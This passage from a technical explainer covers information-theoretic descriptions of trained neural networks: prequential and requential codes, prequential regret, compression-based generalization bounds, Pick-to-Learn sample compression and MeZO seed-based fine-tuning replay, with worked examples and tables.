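The sender and the receiver both have the training code A and the seed s, so both can create the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch with arithmetic coding, using this network's predictions. The receiver computes the same predictions and uses them to decode the batch. Both then train on the batch, which gives them the same slightly better network, and the sender encodes the next batch with that network. After both train on the last batch, the receiver has the trained weights w, although the sender never transmitted any weights.

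If P<sub>i</sub> is the network just before it trains on batch Z<sub>i</sub>, the total length is

L<sub>preq</sub> = the sum over all batches of log<sub>2</sub>(1/P<sub>i</sub>(Z<sub>i</sub>)),

and therefore K(w) ≤ L<sub>preq</sub> + K(A) + K(s) + a constant. L<sub>preq</sub> takes the place of the data term K(D) in the seed bound. Unlike K(D), L<sub>preq</sub> is easy to compute from a log of the losses, as long as the program records each loss before it trains on the batch. If the run goes through the data several times, only the first pass takes bits.

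Suppose a network with a million 16-bit weights trains on five batches of 1,000 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 4,096. The untrained network assigns every token the same probability, so each takes 12 bits. The later losses are invented.

| Batch | Bits per token when sent | Bits for the batch | Bits for the batch under the final model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12,000 | 4,100 | 7,900 |
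| 2 | 8 | 8,000 | 3,900 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 6 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Total | | 35,500 | 20,000 | 15,500 |

Without a model, the 5,000 tokens take 60,000 bits. With the prequential code, the receiver needs 35,500 bits plus the training code and seed, and recovers both the tokens and the weights w, whose file is 16 million bits long. A receiver who already had w could decode the tokens from 20,000 bits. The difference of 15,500 bits is the prequential regret, and more than three quarters of it comes from the first two batches, when the network had learned very little.

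### Labels for digits and photographs

In 2018 it was unclear whether large networks compress their training data when the description has to include the network. Blier and Ollivier tested this on the labels of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. They assumed that the receiver already has the images. Both collections have ten classes, so a label takes 3.32 bits without a model. Sending the weights first would not compress the labels, because a million weights at 32 bits each take about 200 times as many bits as the CIFAR-10 labels.

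Retraining after every label would take far too long, so Blier and Ollivier retrained only when the number of labels had doubled. For CIFAR-10, the sender encodes the first 10 labels without a model, trains on them, encodes the next 10, trains on all 20, encodes the next 20, and so on.

They compared this with the variational code, which researchers had used for neural networks since the 1990s. It describes each weight by a bell curve instead of an exact number. A wider curve specifies the weight less precisely and takes fewer bits. Training directly minimizes the bits for the weights plus the average bits for the labels.

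| Code | MNIST labels (bits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels (bits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Variational | 24,100 | 95.5% | 89,000 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |
| Prequential, switching between models | 4,050 | 99.5% | 34,600 | 93.3% |

The paper also gives a slightly lower figure for the variational code on MNIST, 22,200 bits, but the prequential code is still more than five times shorter. This gap surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training minimizes its own code length and ordinary training does not. They suggested several explanations, such as poor optimization or bell curves that fit the plausible weights badly, but did not settle on one.

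Classical theory did not predict such a gap. For a well-behaved model with d parameters and n labels, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all take the entropy of the labels plus about (d/2) log<sub>2</sub> n bits. With a million weights and 50,000 labels, the extra term would be 7.8 million bits, 47 times the number needed to encode the labels without a model. The measured prequential codes are far shorter, so the number of weights is a very poor guide to how many bits a trained network adds to the code.

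The last row of the table addresses a weakness of the prequential code. A large network that has seen only a few examples tends to make confident wrong predictions, and coding labels with them takes more bits than coding without a model. On CIFAR-10, the best network's predictions became useful after about 1,000 labels, but its total code was longer than the code without a model until about 5,000. The sender can avoid most of this waste by choosing among several networks for each block and telling the receiver which one to use. Sending these choices takes a negligible number of bits, and switching networks saves 10,700 bits. Using a single network and choosing only when to stop training it saves nearly as much.

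Switching also shows that the regret depends on more than the final weights. It lowers the regret by 10,700 bits, but the receiver can still train the same large network on all the labels at the end and obtain the same w.

### A compressor that stores no weights

NNCP, the program that compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia to about 107 megabytes, is a prequential code that people can download and run. *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (Bellard, 2019) describes its first version. The decoder repeats the training, so the compressed file doesn't need to contain any weights.

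The best network in that version was an LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. It had 151 million weights, which take 604 megabytes at 32 bits each. The compressed text took only 128 megabytes, compared with 323 megabytes using gzip, a common compression program.

A Transformer did slightly worse, at 130 megabytes, even though Transformers were already ahead on language-modelling benchmarks. Bellard found that it learned more slowly but predicted about as well or better by the end of the file. Benchmarks usually test only the final model, while a prequential length adds up the losses from the first symbol onward. In *NNCP v2*, Bellard made up for the slow start by training the model again, every 500,000 symbols, on the latest 10 million, which the decoder already has. This adds computing time but no bits, and the new version compressed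 the text to 112 megabytes.

Rounding matters as much here as in any other rerun. If the decoder's arithmetic differed slightly from the encoder's, its probabilities would drift until it decoded a wrong symbol. It would then train on that symbol, and the rest of the output would probably be nonsense. For the 2019 version, Bellard wrote a library that uses only basic 32-bit operations and gives the same results on every processor and operating system. *NNCP v2* uses PyTorch's deterministic mode instead, so decompression is guaranteed to work only on the same hardware and software as compression.

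Decompression also takes at least as long as training. The LSTM compressed about 2.75 kilobytes per second on four processor cores. At that speed, compressing a billion bytes takes more than four days, and decompressing them takes about one and a half times as long.

### The area above the final loss

The prequential code describes the data and the weights together, but no particular part of it describes the weights. By the chain rule, the weights' share is K(w) = K(D, w) − K(D|w), up to small terms. Zhang and colleagues estimate K(D, w) as L<sub>preq</sub> and K(D|w) as the code length of the data under the final model. The difference between these two code lengths is the prequential regret, which is 15,500 bits in the invented example. On a graph of the loss, it is the area between the training curve and the final loss. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work, including that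 of Blier and Ollivier, who interpreted the difference as the information that the weights contain about the data.

Finzi and colleagues use this estimate and point out that it is small, as it should be, for two kinds of data from which a network learns little. If the data are random and the run never repeats them, the loss does not fall, so the area is zero. If the data are very simple, the loss falls almost immediately, so the area is small. The area is large only if the loss falls substantially over a long time.

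However, they give two reasons why the estimate is not rigorous. The first is that both code lengths are only upper bounds on the complexities they replace, so their difference may not be an upper bound on K(w). In the example, suppose that K(D, w) is 35,500 bits, but that the shortest program that produces the data from w takes 15,000 bits instead of 20,000. Then K(w) would be 20,500 bits, and the estimate of 15,500 would be too low.

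The estimate can also be too high, and for OPEN-1B it almost certainly is. If we use the held-out losses for the incoming batches and assume that the loss fell evenly on a logarithmic scale between the measurements at 10, 100 and 400 billion tokens, the area between the loss curve and the final loss is roughly 60 billion bits, but the weight file has only 25.8 billion. When a network learns slowly, each batch takes extra bits to encode, and the estimate counts them as content of the weights. The 60 billion bits are still small compared with the data, which take about 186 gigabytes at the final loss. OPEN-1B's own training run could therefore serve as the decompressor for its corpus, adding about 7.5 gigabytes.

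Finzi and colleagues' other objection is about running time. Even if both code lengths were exact, the chain rule would imply only that some 15,500-bit program prints w, and that program might take impractically long to run. The chain rule's proof relies on listing the outputs of all programs up to a certain length, which is infeasible in practice. The known way to get w from a prequential code is to decode all the data and train on them, which takes the full 35,500 bits. Symmetry of information can fail when running time is limited, so there may be no fast program of the shorter length.

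These faults may not matter much for comparing data sets. Finzi and colleagues compared the estimate with requential codes, which describe a trained model without describing its exact training data. The estimate was typically several times larger, but the two methods usually ranked data sets similarly. They recommend the estimate for rough comparisons because it needs only an existing loss curve.

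Zhang and colleagues objected instead that the estimate includes whatever the final model memorized, because memorizing the training data lowers the final training loss. For example, the random answers to the 3,830 modular additions take at least about 26,100 bits to send, on average. Once the network has memorized them, they take almost no bits under the final model, so the regret is at least about 26,100 bits. Now suppose the answers are correct sums, but the network predicts new ones no better than chance until it has seen nearly all the training pairs. The prequential length, and therefore the regret, would be about the same, although this network ends up with a rule that works on new pairs.

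Zhang and colleagues propose encoding a separate set of examples twice, once starting from the untrained network and once from the trained one, and taking the difference in length. This difference stayed close to zero for networks trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) keeps the prequential length of the training labels but subtracts the final model's loss on test data, so good performance on memorized examples no longer increases the difference.

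### What the regret is an upper bound on

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for a description length that the regret does bound. In their setup, the receiver already has the inputs X but not the labels Y. If X stays fixed and new labels are drawn at random from the same source, training ends with different weights. Let T(w|X) be the probability of ending with weights w. A code designed for this distribution takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/T(w|X)) bits to describe w. They prove that, under a condition on the final network, the average regret is at least the average length of this description.

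The proof for deterministic training is short. Leaving X out of the notation, let P(Y) be the true probability of the labels, P<sub>preq</sub>(Y) the probability that the prequential code gives them, and P<sub>w</sub>(Y) the probability that the final network gives them. The regret R is log<sub>2</sub>(P<sub>w</sub>(Y)/P<sub>preq</sub>(Y)). The condition is

P<sub>w</sub>(Y) ≥ T(Y|w),

where T(Y|w) is the probability that the labels were Y, given that training ended with w. Replacing P<sub>w</sub>(Y) by T(Y|w) can therefore only lower the expression, and splitting the result in two gives

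R ≥ log<sub>2</sub>(T(Y|w)/P(Y)) + log<sub>2</sub>(P(Y)/P<sub>preq</sub>(Y)).

By Bayes' rule, T(Y|w)/P(Y) equals T(w|Y)/T(w). In a deterministic run the labels determine the weights, so T(w|Y) is 1 and the left-hand term is log<sub>2</sub>(1/T(w)), the description length of w. The remaining term is never negative on average, because no code has a shorter average length than the one based on the true probabilities.

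For example, suppose the labels are three coin flips, so there are eight equally likely label sequences. If four of them lead to one set of weights and four to another, describing w takes one bit. The condition requires the final network to give the actual labels a probability of at least 1/4, so it encodes them in at most two bits. Any prequential code uses at least three bits on average, so the average regret is at least one bit.

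The condition fails if the network underfits. If the final network still predicts every label with probability 1/2, it gives the sequence a probability of 1/8. The regret can then be zero, although w still takes one bit to describe. The condition also fails under strong memorization. If all eight sequences lead to different weights, w determines the labels, so T(Y|w) is 1. To meet the condition, the final network would have to predict the labels with probability 1, which networks with ordinary probability outputs don't do.

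Yang and colleagues think many label sequences typically lead to the same weights. This seems doubtful for exact weights, because changing one label changes at least one update, and training can amplify even a one-bit difference in the weights. Nobody can check the condition directly, because T has no known formula for real networks.

A slightly weaker result holds without the condition. In a deterministic run with fixed inputs, the weights cannot have more entropy than the labels, and the average length of the prequential code is at least the entropy of the labels. The average regret is therefore at least the average description length of w minus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network. That number of bits is close to zero if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly.

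By the same argument, the description length is never more than the entropy of the labels given the inputs, which is low for photographs because most leave little doubt about their label. In modular addition the pairs determine the answers, so with a fixed seed training can end in only one way, and w takes zero bits to describe under T. This is true of both the memorizing network at epoch 1,400 and the generalizing one at epoch 14,000. A short code based on T doesn't make a network simple in any ordinary sense, because the code assumes a receiver who knows how the labels arise and what training would do with each possible set of labels.

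If training uses unrecorded random numbers, the theorem subtracts the entropy that the weights still have once the labels are known, leaving the information that the weights and labels share. Yang and colleagues justify the subtraction with the bits-back argument. The sender uses the bits of some other message to choose one of the many networks that training could have produced. A receiver who knows the final network and the labels can work out the choice and recover that message, so those bits need not be counted. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld's bound, by contrast, includes the full entropy of the random outcome.

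### Whether a low regret guarantees few errors

Yang and colleagues then derive a limit on errors. They randomly split m + n examples into m for training and n for testing, and apply an existing theorem that relates the test error to the length of a description chosen independently of the split. T depends on which inputs are in the training set, so their description has to specify the split as well as the weights. There are C(m+n, m) ways to choose the m training examples from the m + n examples, so specifying the split takes log<sub>2</sub> C(m+n, m) bits.

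That term makes the limit useless for any m and n, even if the regret is zero. For example, four examples can be split into two for training and two for testing in six ways. Suppose a network gets both training examples right and both test examples wrong. If its two errors had been fixed in advance, a random split would put both in the test set with probability 1/6. The theorem rules out an outcome only if this probability is below a threshold. Here the threshold is at most δ/12, where δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. Since 1/6 is larger, the theorem can't rule out a network that gets every test example wrong.

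The same happens at every size. With no training errors, the probability that all n errors land in the test set is 1/C(m+n, m), and the threshold is at most δ/2 times that probability. Training errors only raise the probability. Yang and colleagues' version for random training has the same problem. With equal numbers of training and test examples, the quantity it limits cannot exceed 1 bit per training example, but the bits needed to specify the split alone bring the limit to nearly 2 bits per training example for large sets.

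The evidence that the regret predicts generalization is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each on 15,000 images, with three depths, three strengths of weight decay, three batch sizes, four seeds and five random subsets. They sent the labels in up to 40 blocks of increasing size. Among the networks with training accuracy above 85 percent, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in accuracy.

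Correlations were again above 0.9 for 99 networks trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three of the networks had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length. These three had strong weight decay and classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly, so they clearly underfit.

The regret per label and the gap in loss would be close even if description length had nothing to do with generalization, which makes the correlations less surprising. Each block consists of images that the network has not yet trained on, so the loss on it is a held-out loss. The regret per label is the average of these held-out losses minus the final training loss, and the gap in loss is the test loss minus the same final training loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, networks that had already trained on at least about 6,600 of the 15,000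 images encoded the second half of the labels. The regret may still be useful where test data are scarce, since it needs only the training set, but it requires retraining the network up to 40 times.

### Which features a network learns as data grow

Marty and colleagues use the area above the final loss to predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. To estimate the description length of a model that uses only one feature, such as the colour of a digit, they trained networks on images in which everything except that feature was shuffled. They took the area above the final loss as the model's description length, and the loss on held-out data gave the number of bits per label. The network should then use the feature with the shortest two-part code. They also included partly trained models, which have learned a feature only roughly and have a smaller area.

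In one setting, the colour agreed with the label in 75 percent of the images and the digit's shape agreed in all of them. A model that uses only colour needs at least 0.81 bits per label, while an ideal model of shape needs none. Shape takes longer to learn, so it has the higher description length, but with enough labels the saving on each one outweighs the extra length.

In another setting, 15 percent of the labels contradicted the digit's shape, so coding the labels from shape alone takes at least 0.61 bits per label on average. The relation between colour and label was reversed in half of the images, and a watermark showed which relation applied. A network could predict every label from the colour and watermark together, but it had to learn 100 arbitrary patterns to do so. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more data.

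Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. Making a feature noisier caused the networks to stop using it sooner, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch to them. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, using both features for a while. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because each of its candidate models uses only one kind of feature.

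The objection that the area isn't a true bound on K(w) matters less here, because the prediction depends only on differences between features. A bigger concern is that the area measures how quickly this kind of network learns a feature, so it is partly true by construction that such networks first adopt the features they learn quickly. The theory still has to predict how much data is needed for each switch, and it did so well, but only for small networks with two hidden layers on an artificial task. Marty and colleagues chose a simple task because every point on the loss curve requires training a new network from scratch.

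## Shorter codes for the training run

A prequential code contains the exact training data, but a network trained on a different sample of the same kind of text would usually perform about as well. Someone who only needs an equally good network doesn't need the original data. Leaving it out makes the code much shorter, because most of the prequential code has little to do with what the network learned. Qiu and colleagues split the code's average length into two parts. One is the entropy of the data, which takes up space even if every prediction is perfect and keeps growing at the same rate after the network has stopped improving. The other is the gap between the network's predictions and the true probabilities, which shrinks during training.

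The requential code avoids the entropy part. The sender trains a student network on text that the student itself generates, and uses a teacher network to choose which samples to train on. The description contains only these choices.

### Sending a suitable sample instead of a particular one

The requential code uses a technique called relative entropy coding. Suppose the sender and receiver share a model P, which predicts that the next word is "blue" or "grey" with probability 1/2 each. Only the sender has Q, a better model that gives "blue" a probability of 3/4 and "grey" 1/4. The sender wants the receiver to get a word drawn from Q, but it doesn't matter which word.

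The sender and receiver use the same seeded generator to draw the same list of proposals from P. The sender goes through the list, accepting every "blue" and accepting each "grey" with probability 1/3. On average, 12 proposals include six "blue" and six "grey", and the sender accepts all six "blue" and two of the "grey". Three quarters of the accepted words are therefore "blue", as Q requires. If the first proposal is "grey" and the sender rejects it, and the second is "blue", the sender transmits its position, 2. The receiver then takes the second word from its own copy of the list, without needing Q.

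In general, the sender accepts a proposal x with probability Q(x)/(R × P(x)), where R is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), here 3/2. The number of bits needed depends on how much the two models disagree, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of log<sub>2</sub>(Q(x)/P(x)) over samples x drawn from Q.

In the example, KL is 3/4 × log<sub>2</sub>(3/2) + 1/4 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/2), or about 0.19 bits. Sending one particular word with P's predictions takes 1 bit, which is the 0.81 bits of entropy in Q plus the 0.19 bits of disagreement. Relative entropy coding needs about 0.19 bits per word. If P and Q were identical, the sender could always choose the first proposal.

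An index can't take a fraction of a bit, so the sender treats a large batch of words as a single sample. With simple rejection, R for a million such words is (3/2)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, so the index takes about 585,000 bits, although KL is only 189,000. A better rule is to give each proposal a random arrival time T, which increases down the list, and select the proposal with the smallest T × P(x)/Q(x). This favours early proposals and those more likely under Q than under P. The selected proposal still has exactly the probabilities of Q, and the base-2 logarithm of its index averages at most KL + 1.54.

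The index must also be self-delimiting. Qiu and colleagues use a code that writes the number j in at most log<sub>2</sub> j + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1 + log<sub>2</sub> j) + 1 bits. Combining these two limits, they prove that the average message takes at most

KL + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits.

A slightly shorter code exists if the receiver knows KL, but computing KL requires the teacher, which the receiver doesn't have. For the million words, the last two terms add up to about 40 bits, so they hardly matter.

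### The requential code step by step

The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student, P<sub>0</sub>, and the same seed. At step t, they use the seed to draw the same list of proposals from the current student, P<sub>t</sub>. Each proposal is a whole batch of text. The sender selects one using the teacher, Q<sub>t</sub>, and transmits its index. Both sides then train the student on the selected batch, which gives them the same P<sub>t+1</sub>. Before the next step, the sender also updates the teacher, usually by training it on real data.

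The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. It doesn't have to generate the rejected proposals either, since a counter-based generator can go straight to any position in the list. Decoding therefore takes about as long as ordinary training. If w′ stands for the student's final weights and L<sub>req</sub> for the total length of the messages, then

K(w′) ≤ L<sub>req</sub> + K(A) + K(s) + a constant.

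L<sub>req</sub> replaces the data term of the seed bound. It depends on how much the student and teacher disagree at each step, not directly on the number of weights or the entropy of the data.

Qiu and colleagues did not encode any networks, because the code length can be found by drawing each batch directly from the teacher, which gives it the same distribution as the selected proposal, and adding up the KL values. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of an ordinary training run, or 1.33 times if the teacher's checkpoints already exist. Finzi and colleagues report that in practice it was 2 to 10 times slower than an ordinary run, because generating text from the teacher is slow.

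The length of a real message would depend partly on chance. For a student with 100 million weights, Qiu and colleagues estimate with 99 percent confidence that chance would add less than 1 percent to the total. Their proof assumes that the sender can draw an unlimited number of proposals. This is acceptable for a bound on K because the bound only requires that a short description exists.

### How far trained networks compress

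The main comparison uses networks with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. One learned English text character by character, another learned web text split into the usual word pieces, and a third learned small greyscale images pixel by pixel. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. All three students compressed to less than 4 bits per weight, or 50 megabytes, which was well below even the prequential regret.

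For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about 1 bit per weight. At that rate, a student model with 100 million weights fits into about 12.5 megabytes. Quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits, can't go below 1 bit per weight, and the best methods need up to 4 bits to avoid losing much accuracy.

Larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, because they learn more from each token. Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 1.7 million to 247 million weights on character-level text and on images, and networks with up to a billion weights on web text. They measured how many bits each network had used when it reached the final loss of the smallest one.

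Ensembles gave the same result. The researchers trained one, two, four or eight networks of 77 million weights on a single stream of selected text, each from a different initial seed, and averaged their predictions to form the student. Averaging removes some of the random variation between networks, so the ensemble stays closer to the teacher and the messages are shorter. One set of messages rebuilds all eight networks.

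These results do not show that a large network has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than a small one with the same loss. A receiver who has decoded the large student can generate text from it with a seeded generator and train a small network on that text. This adds only a seed and some code to the description. If the small network reaches the same loss, its description is hardly longer than the large one's, even if its requential code is much longer. Qiu and colleagues similarly attribute part of the advantage to the greater computation large networks use for encoding, and suggest that large models could help encode the training data of small ones.

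The code also ranks kinds of data by how much a network learns from them. Besides text, images and random strings, the comparison included trivially repetitive strings, and the networks learned almost as little from these as from random ones. The prequential code can't rank data this way. It gave similar lengths for text, images and random strings because all three have high entropy.

### A guarantee for new text

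A description with no data term can provide a useful guarantee about performance on new data, which the seed bound could not do. The version for language models is

loss on new text ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

with losses in nats per token. V is the size of the vocabulary, Σ depends on how much the losses vary from token to token, and C is the length of the description in nats divided by the number of real training tokens, apart from a tiny term for the confidence level. The guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed model, which mixes a small share of uniform guessing into its predictions so that no token has a probability near zero. The sender used the training data to choose the messages, but the length of the messages already accounts for this.

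The table gives the penalty, without the Σ term, for 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,257. The last row includes the training data at 3 bits per token.

| Description | Bits per weight | C | Penalty (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requential code | 1 | 0.035 | 0.64 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 4 | 0.139 | 2.03 |
| Data, code and seed | 60 | 2.08 | 24.5 |

A uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats, so a guarantee with a penalty of 24.5 nats is useless. The penalty for 4-bit weights is large but still allows a useful guarantee. Qiu and colleagues favored quantization by assuming that rounding the weights does not raise the loss, but the requential guarantee was still better for models trained on 20 tokens per weight.

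The guaranteed loss also fell as the networks grew. On character-level text, with 2 billion tokens for every network, it fell from 1.51 nats for the smallest to 1.38 for the largest. With 20 tokens per weight, the number of bits per weight decreased as a power of the network's size. If this continued indefinitely, the penalty would approach zero. But the trend comes from networks with at most about a billion weights, and there is no proof that it continues.

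Repeating the data makes the guarantee worse. When a network trained on 100 million tokens for several epochs, the training loss kept falling, but the penalty rose faster, and the best guarantee came after about one epoch. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as predicting gradual overfitting through memorization. The prediction follows partly from how the penalty is calculated, since every additional step lengthens the code while the number of real tokens stays at 100 million. The penalty would rise even if the later epochs did not harm the network's performance on new text.

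### How far the result depends on the teacher

Any teacher gives a valid description of the resulting student, but a bad teacher can make the description much longer or the student much worse. If the teacher is always identical to the student, the messages take almost no bits and the student learns nothing. Code lengths are therefore comparable only between students with the same loss.

A teacher that is too far ahead of the student wastes bits. For small differences, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two models, while the distance the student moves in one step is roughly proportional to its distance from the teacher. Under these assumptions, halving the teacher's lead doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same point, but each step needs a quarter as many bits, so the total is halved. The sender could reduce the length further by taking more, smaller steps,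 until the fixed bits per message and the noise in training became significant.

Qiu and colleagues use a teacher with the same architecture, settings and initial weights as the student, so KL starts at zero. To shorten the code, they generate text from a moving average of the teacher's recent weights, so that no bits are used to make the student follow random fluctuations. They also reset the teacher to the student's current state from time to time and train it on real data until it recovers its earlier loss. The student isn't trained during this time, so this adds no bits. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. The first reset comes after 100 steps, and each later one after 1.5 times as many steps as the one before.

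The resets require extra real data. For students trained on 2 billion tokens of web text, the teacher could use up to 20 billion. The guarantee for new text therefore uses the teacher's count of real tokens, not the student's.

Finzi and colleagues also average the teacher's weights, but instead of resetting the teacher, they pause it whenever KL exceeds a limit so the student can catch up. They analyze a teacher that never changes as well. If its predictions are close to the true probabilities and the student ends up matching it, the requential length is approximately the prequential regret. That regret is typically several times the requential length with a moving teacher, so the choice of teacher can change the requential length severalfold.

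The absolute lengths are thus upper limits that better teachers could lower, and Qiu and colleagues expect substantial improvements. Comparisons between networks or data sets are probably more reliable, because the same method produced all the teachers. They could still mislead if the method works better for some networks or data than for others. Finzi and colleagues consider such errors unlikely to change the ranking of data sets that are far apart.

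### Why nobody sends networks this way yet

To encode a batch, the sender has to draw about 2<sup>KL</sup> proposals. At 1 bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, KL averages 0.05 bits per token. A batch of 524,288 tokens has a KL of about 26,000 bits, and no computer could search through 2<sup>26,000</sup> proposals. Smaller blocks of text require less searching, but the additional bits for each message then make up a larger share of the total. The table applies the formulas of Qiu and colleagues to the average of 0.05 bits per token.

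| Tokens per message | KL (bits) | Longest average message (bits) | Bits per weight | Encoding time (training runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 23 |
| 200 | 10 | 22.1 | 2.2 | 685 |
| 400 | 20 | 34.0 | 1.7 | 700,000 |
| 524,288 | 26,214 | 26,249 | 1.0 | about 10<sup>7,891</sup> |

With 100 tokens per message, someone could encode a small network and still use fewer than 4 bits per weight. The actual encoding times would be longer, because KL varies during training and the steps with the largest KL take up most of the time.

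The requential code also describes the student, not the teacher, so it gives no bound on K(w) for a network already trained in the usual way, such as OPEN-1B. The network's owner could use it as a teacher to train a student with similar behaviour, but the student would have different weights and usually a somewhat higher loss. Quantization changes the weights too, but it can be applied directly to a finished network without a new training run.

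Like any description that replays a run, the code still includes information that the student has forgotten. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a code could remove this information.

### Describing a network by a few of its examples

Sample compression uses only a small part of the real training data. A learning algorithm has a sample compression scheme if some procedure can rebuild the trained predictor exactly from a few of the training examples, sometimes with a short additional message. The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, has one automatically because its boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues note in *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (2025) that deep neural networks had no such scheme until recently.

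Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan and colleagues introduced in 2024, provides one. It starts with a fixed initial network and an empty set of chosen examples. In each round, it tests the network on all the training data, adds the example with the highest loss to the set, and trains the network on the set. It stops when every example outside the set has a loss below a chosen threshold.

The receiver needs the chosen examples but not the order in which the algorithm added them. At each step, the algorithm added the example with the highest loss in the whole training set, so that example also had the highest loss among the chosen examples not yet added. A receiver who runs the same procedure on the chosen examples alone will add them in the same order and get the same weights, if the training is deterministic. Sending only the chosen examples shortens the data term. A thousand CIFAR-10 photographs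 take about 3 megabytes uncompressed, and the full training set takes 154.

The guarantee for new data treats the examples outside the set as a test. This is not quite a fair test, since the algorithm looked at their losses when it decided which ones to leave out. The guarantee corrects for this by counting the number of ways to choose k examples from n, written C(n, k). If the network makes no errors on the remaining n − k examples and no additional message is needed, the bound that Comeau and colleagues use becomes

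error on new data ≤ 1 − e<sup>−ε</sup>, with ε = ln(2 C(n, k) √(n − k) / (ζ δ)) / (n − k),

where δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails and ζ = 6/(π<sup>2</sup>(k + 1)<sup>2</sup>). The table gives the result for 50,000 training examples and δ = 5 percent.

| Examples chosen | Bits to specify which ones | Guaranteed error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,040 | below 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 7,070 | below 9.6% |
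| 10,000 | 36,100 | below 47% |

The guarantee is therefore strong only if the network can learn the task from a small fraction of the data. With random labels, the algorithm would have to choose nearly all the examples, and the bound would rightly become useless, because random labels can't be predicted from other examples.

A receiver who has all the training data could rerun the selection without the list of chosen examples, so K(w|D) is still at most the length of the code and seed. That shorter description gives no guarantee, because it uses the examples that are supposed to serve as a test. The initial network must be independent of the examples for the same reason.

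Comeau and colleagues extended Pick-to-Learn to networks that learn several tasks in sequence, which tend to forget the earlier ones. Their version stores some of the examples that the algorithm did not choose from each old task. While the network learns a new task, the algorithm can choose stored examples on which the loss has become high, and it gives examples from old tasks extra weight because there are few of them. This gives a guarantee for every task at the same time. They calculated guarantees for ten successive tasks made from CIFAR-100 and found that the guarantees followed the general trend of the test errors.

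### Replaying fine-tuning from one number per step

Fine-tuning can have an even shorter description if the training method changes the weights only along random directions. Ordinary training uses the data to compute a separate change for every weight, so a replay needs the data. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) use MeZO, a method that reduces the information each step takes from the data to one number. They wanted to save memory, because computing gradients the usual way can take up to 12 times as much memory as running the model.

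At each step, a seed generates a random direction z, with one number per weight. MeZO measures the loss ℓ<sub>+</sub> on a batch after adding εz to the weights, and the loss ℓ<sub>−</sub> after subtracting εz from them, where ε is small. It then computes

g = (ℓ<sub>+</sub> − ℓ<sub>−</sub>)/(2ε)

and changes the weights by −ηgz, where η is the step size. The number g is an estimate of how steeply the loss rises along z. Anyone with the original model, the seed and the list of g values can regenerate every direction and repeat all the updates, without the training data and without running the model.

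For a model with 66 billion weights and 20,000 steps, Malladi and colleagues report a file of less than 0.1 megabytes. The arithmetic is right. At 2 bytes per step, the list takes 40 kilobytes, and it would still take only 80 if each g had 32 bits. They give 38 megabytes for LoRA, a common type of small adapter, and 12 megabytes for another adapter method. The model itself takes 132 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the receiver must already have it. For T steps, the bound relative to the base weights is

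K(w|base) ≤ 16T + K(A) + K(s) + a constant.

This bound has no data term, but it isn't always smaller than a bound with one. Malladi and colleagues used 1,000 training examples for each task. If these average 30 tokens at 3 bits per token, they take about 11 kilobytes, less than the list of g values. The list is shorter when the examples are long or numerous. Its length also limits what fine-tuning can add to the model, so 20,000 steps can transfer at most 320,000 bits to the weights from a data set of any size.

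Such small amounts of information are often enough. On a model with 13 billion weights, the best version of MeZO beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within one percentage point of it on 7 of 11 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 73.8 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. MeZO also took 20,000 steps instead of 625, though each step was much faster. It worked only with prompts that made the task resemble the text the model had learned to predict.

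### Getting the same bits back

Rounding makes the replay harder than the formula suggests. MeZO saves memory by changing the weights in place. It adds εz, subtracts 2εz, and adds εz again to restore the original weights before the update. With exact arithmetic, these operations cancel out. But if values are rounded to three significant decimal digits, a weight of 1.00 with an εz of 0.004 doesn't return to its original value. The first addition gives 1.00, the subtraction gives 0.992, and the last addition gives 0.996 instead of 1.00.

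In *ZOCheck*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a replay that skips these operations and applies only the final updates. In 16-bit arithmetic, its difference from a replay that included them grew at every measurement from 200 to 800 steps. Their system repeats all the operations in the original order on a CPU while a GPU continues the training, so that a run can resume after a crash. They hashed the weights after every step, and runs with one or three crashes matched an uninterrupted run bit for bit.

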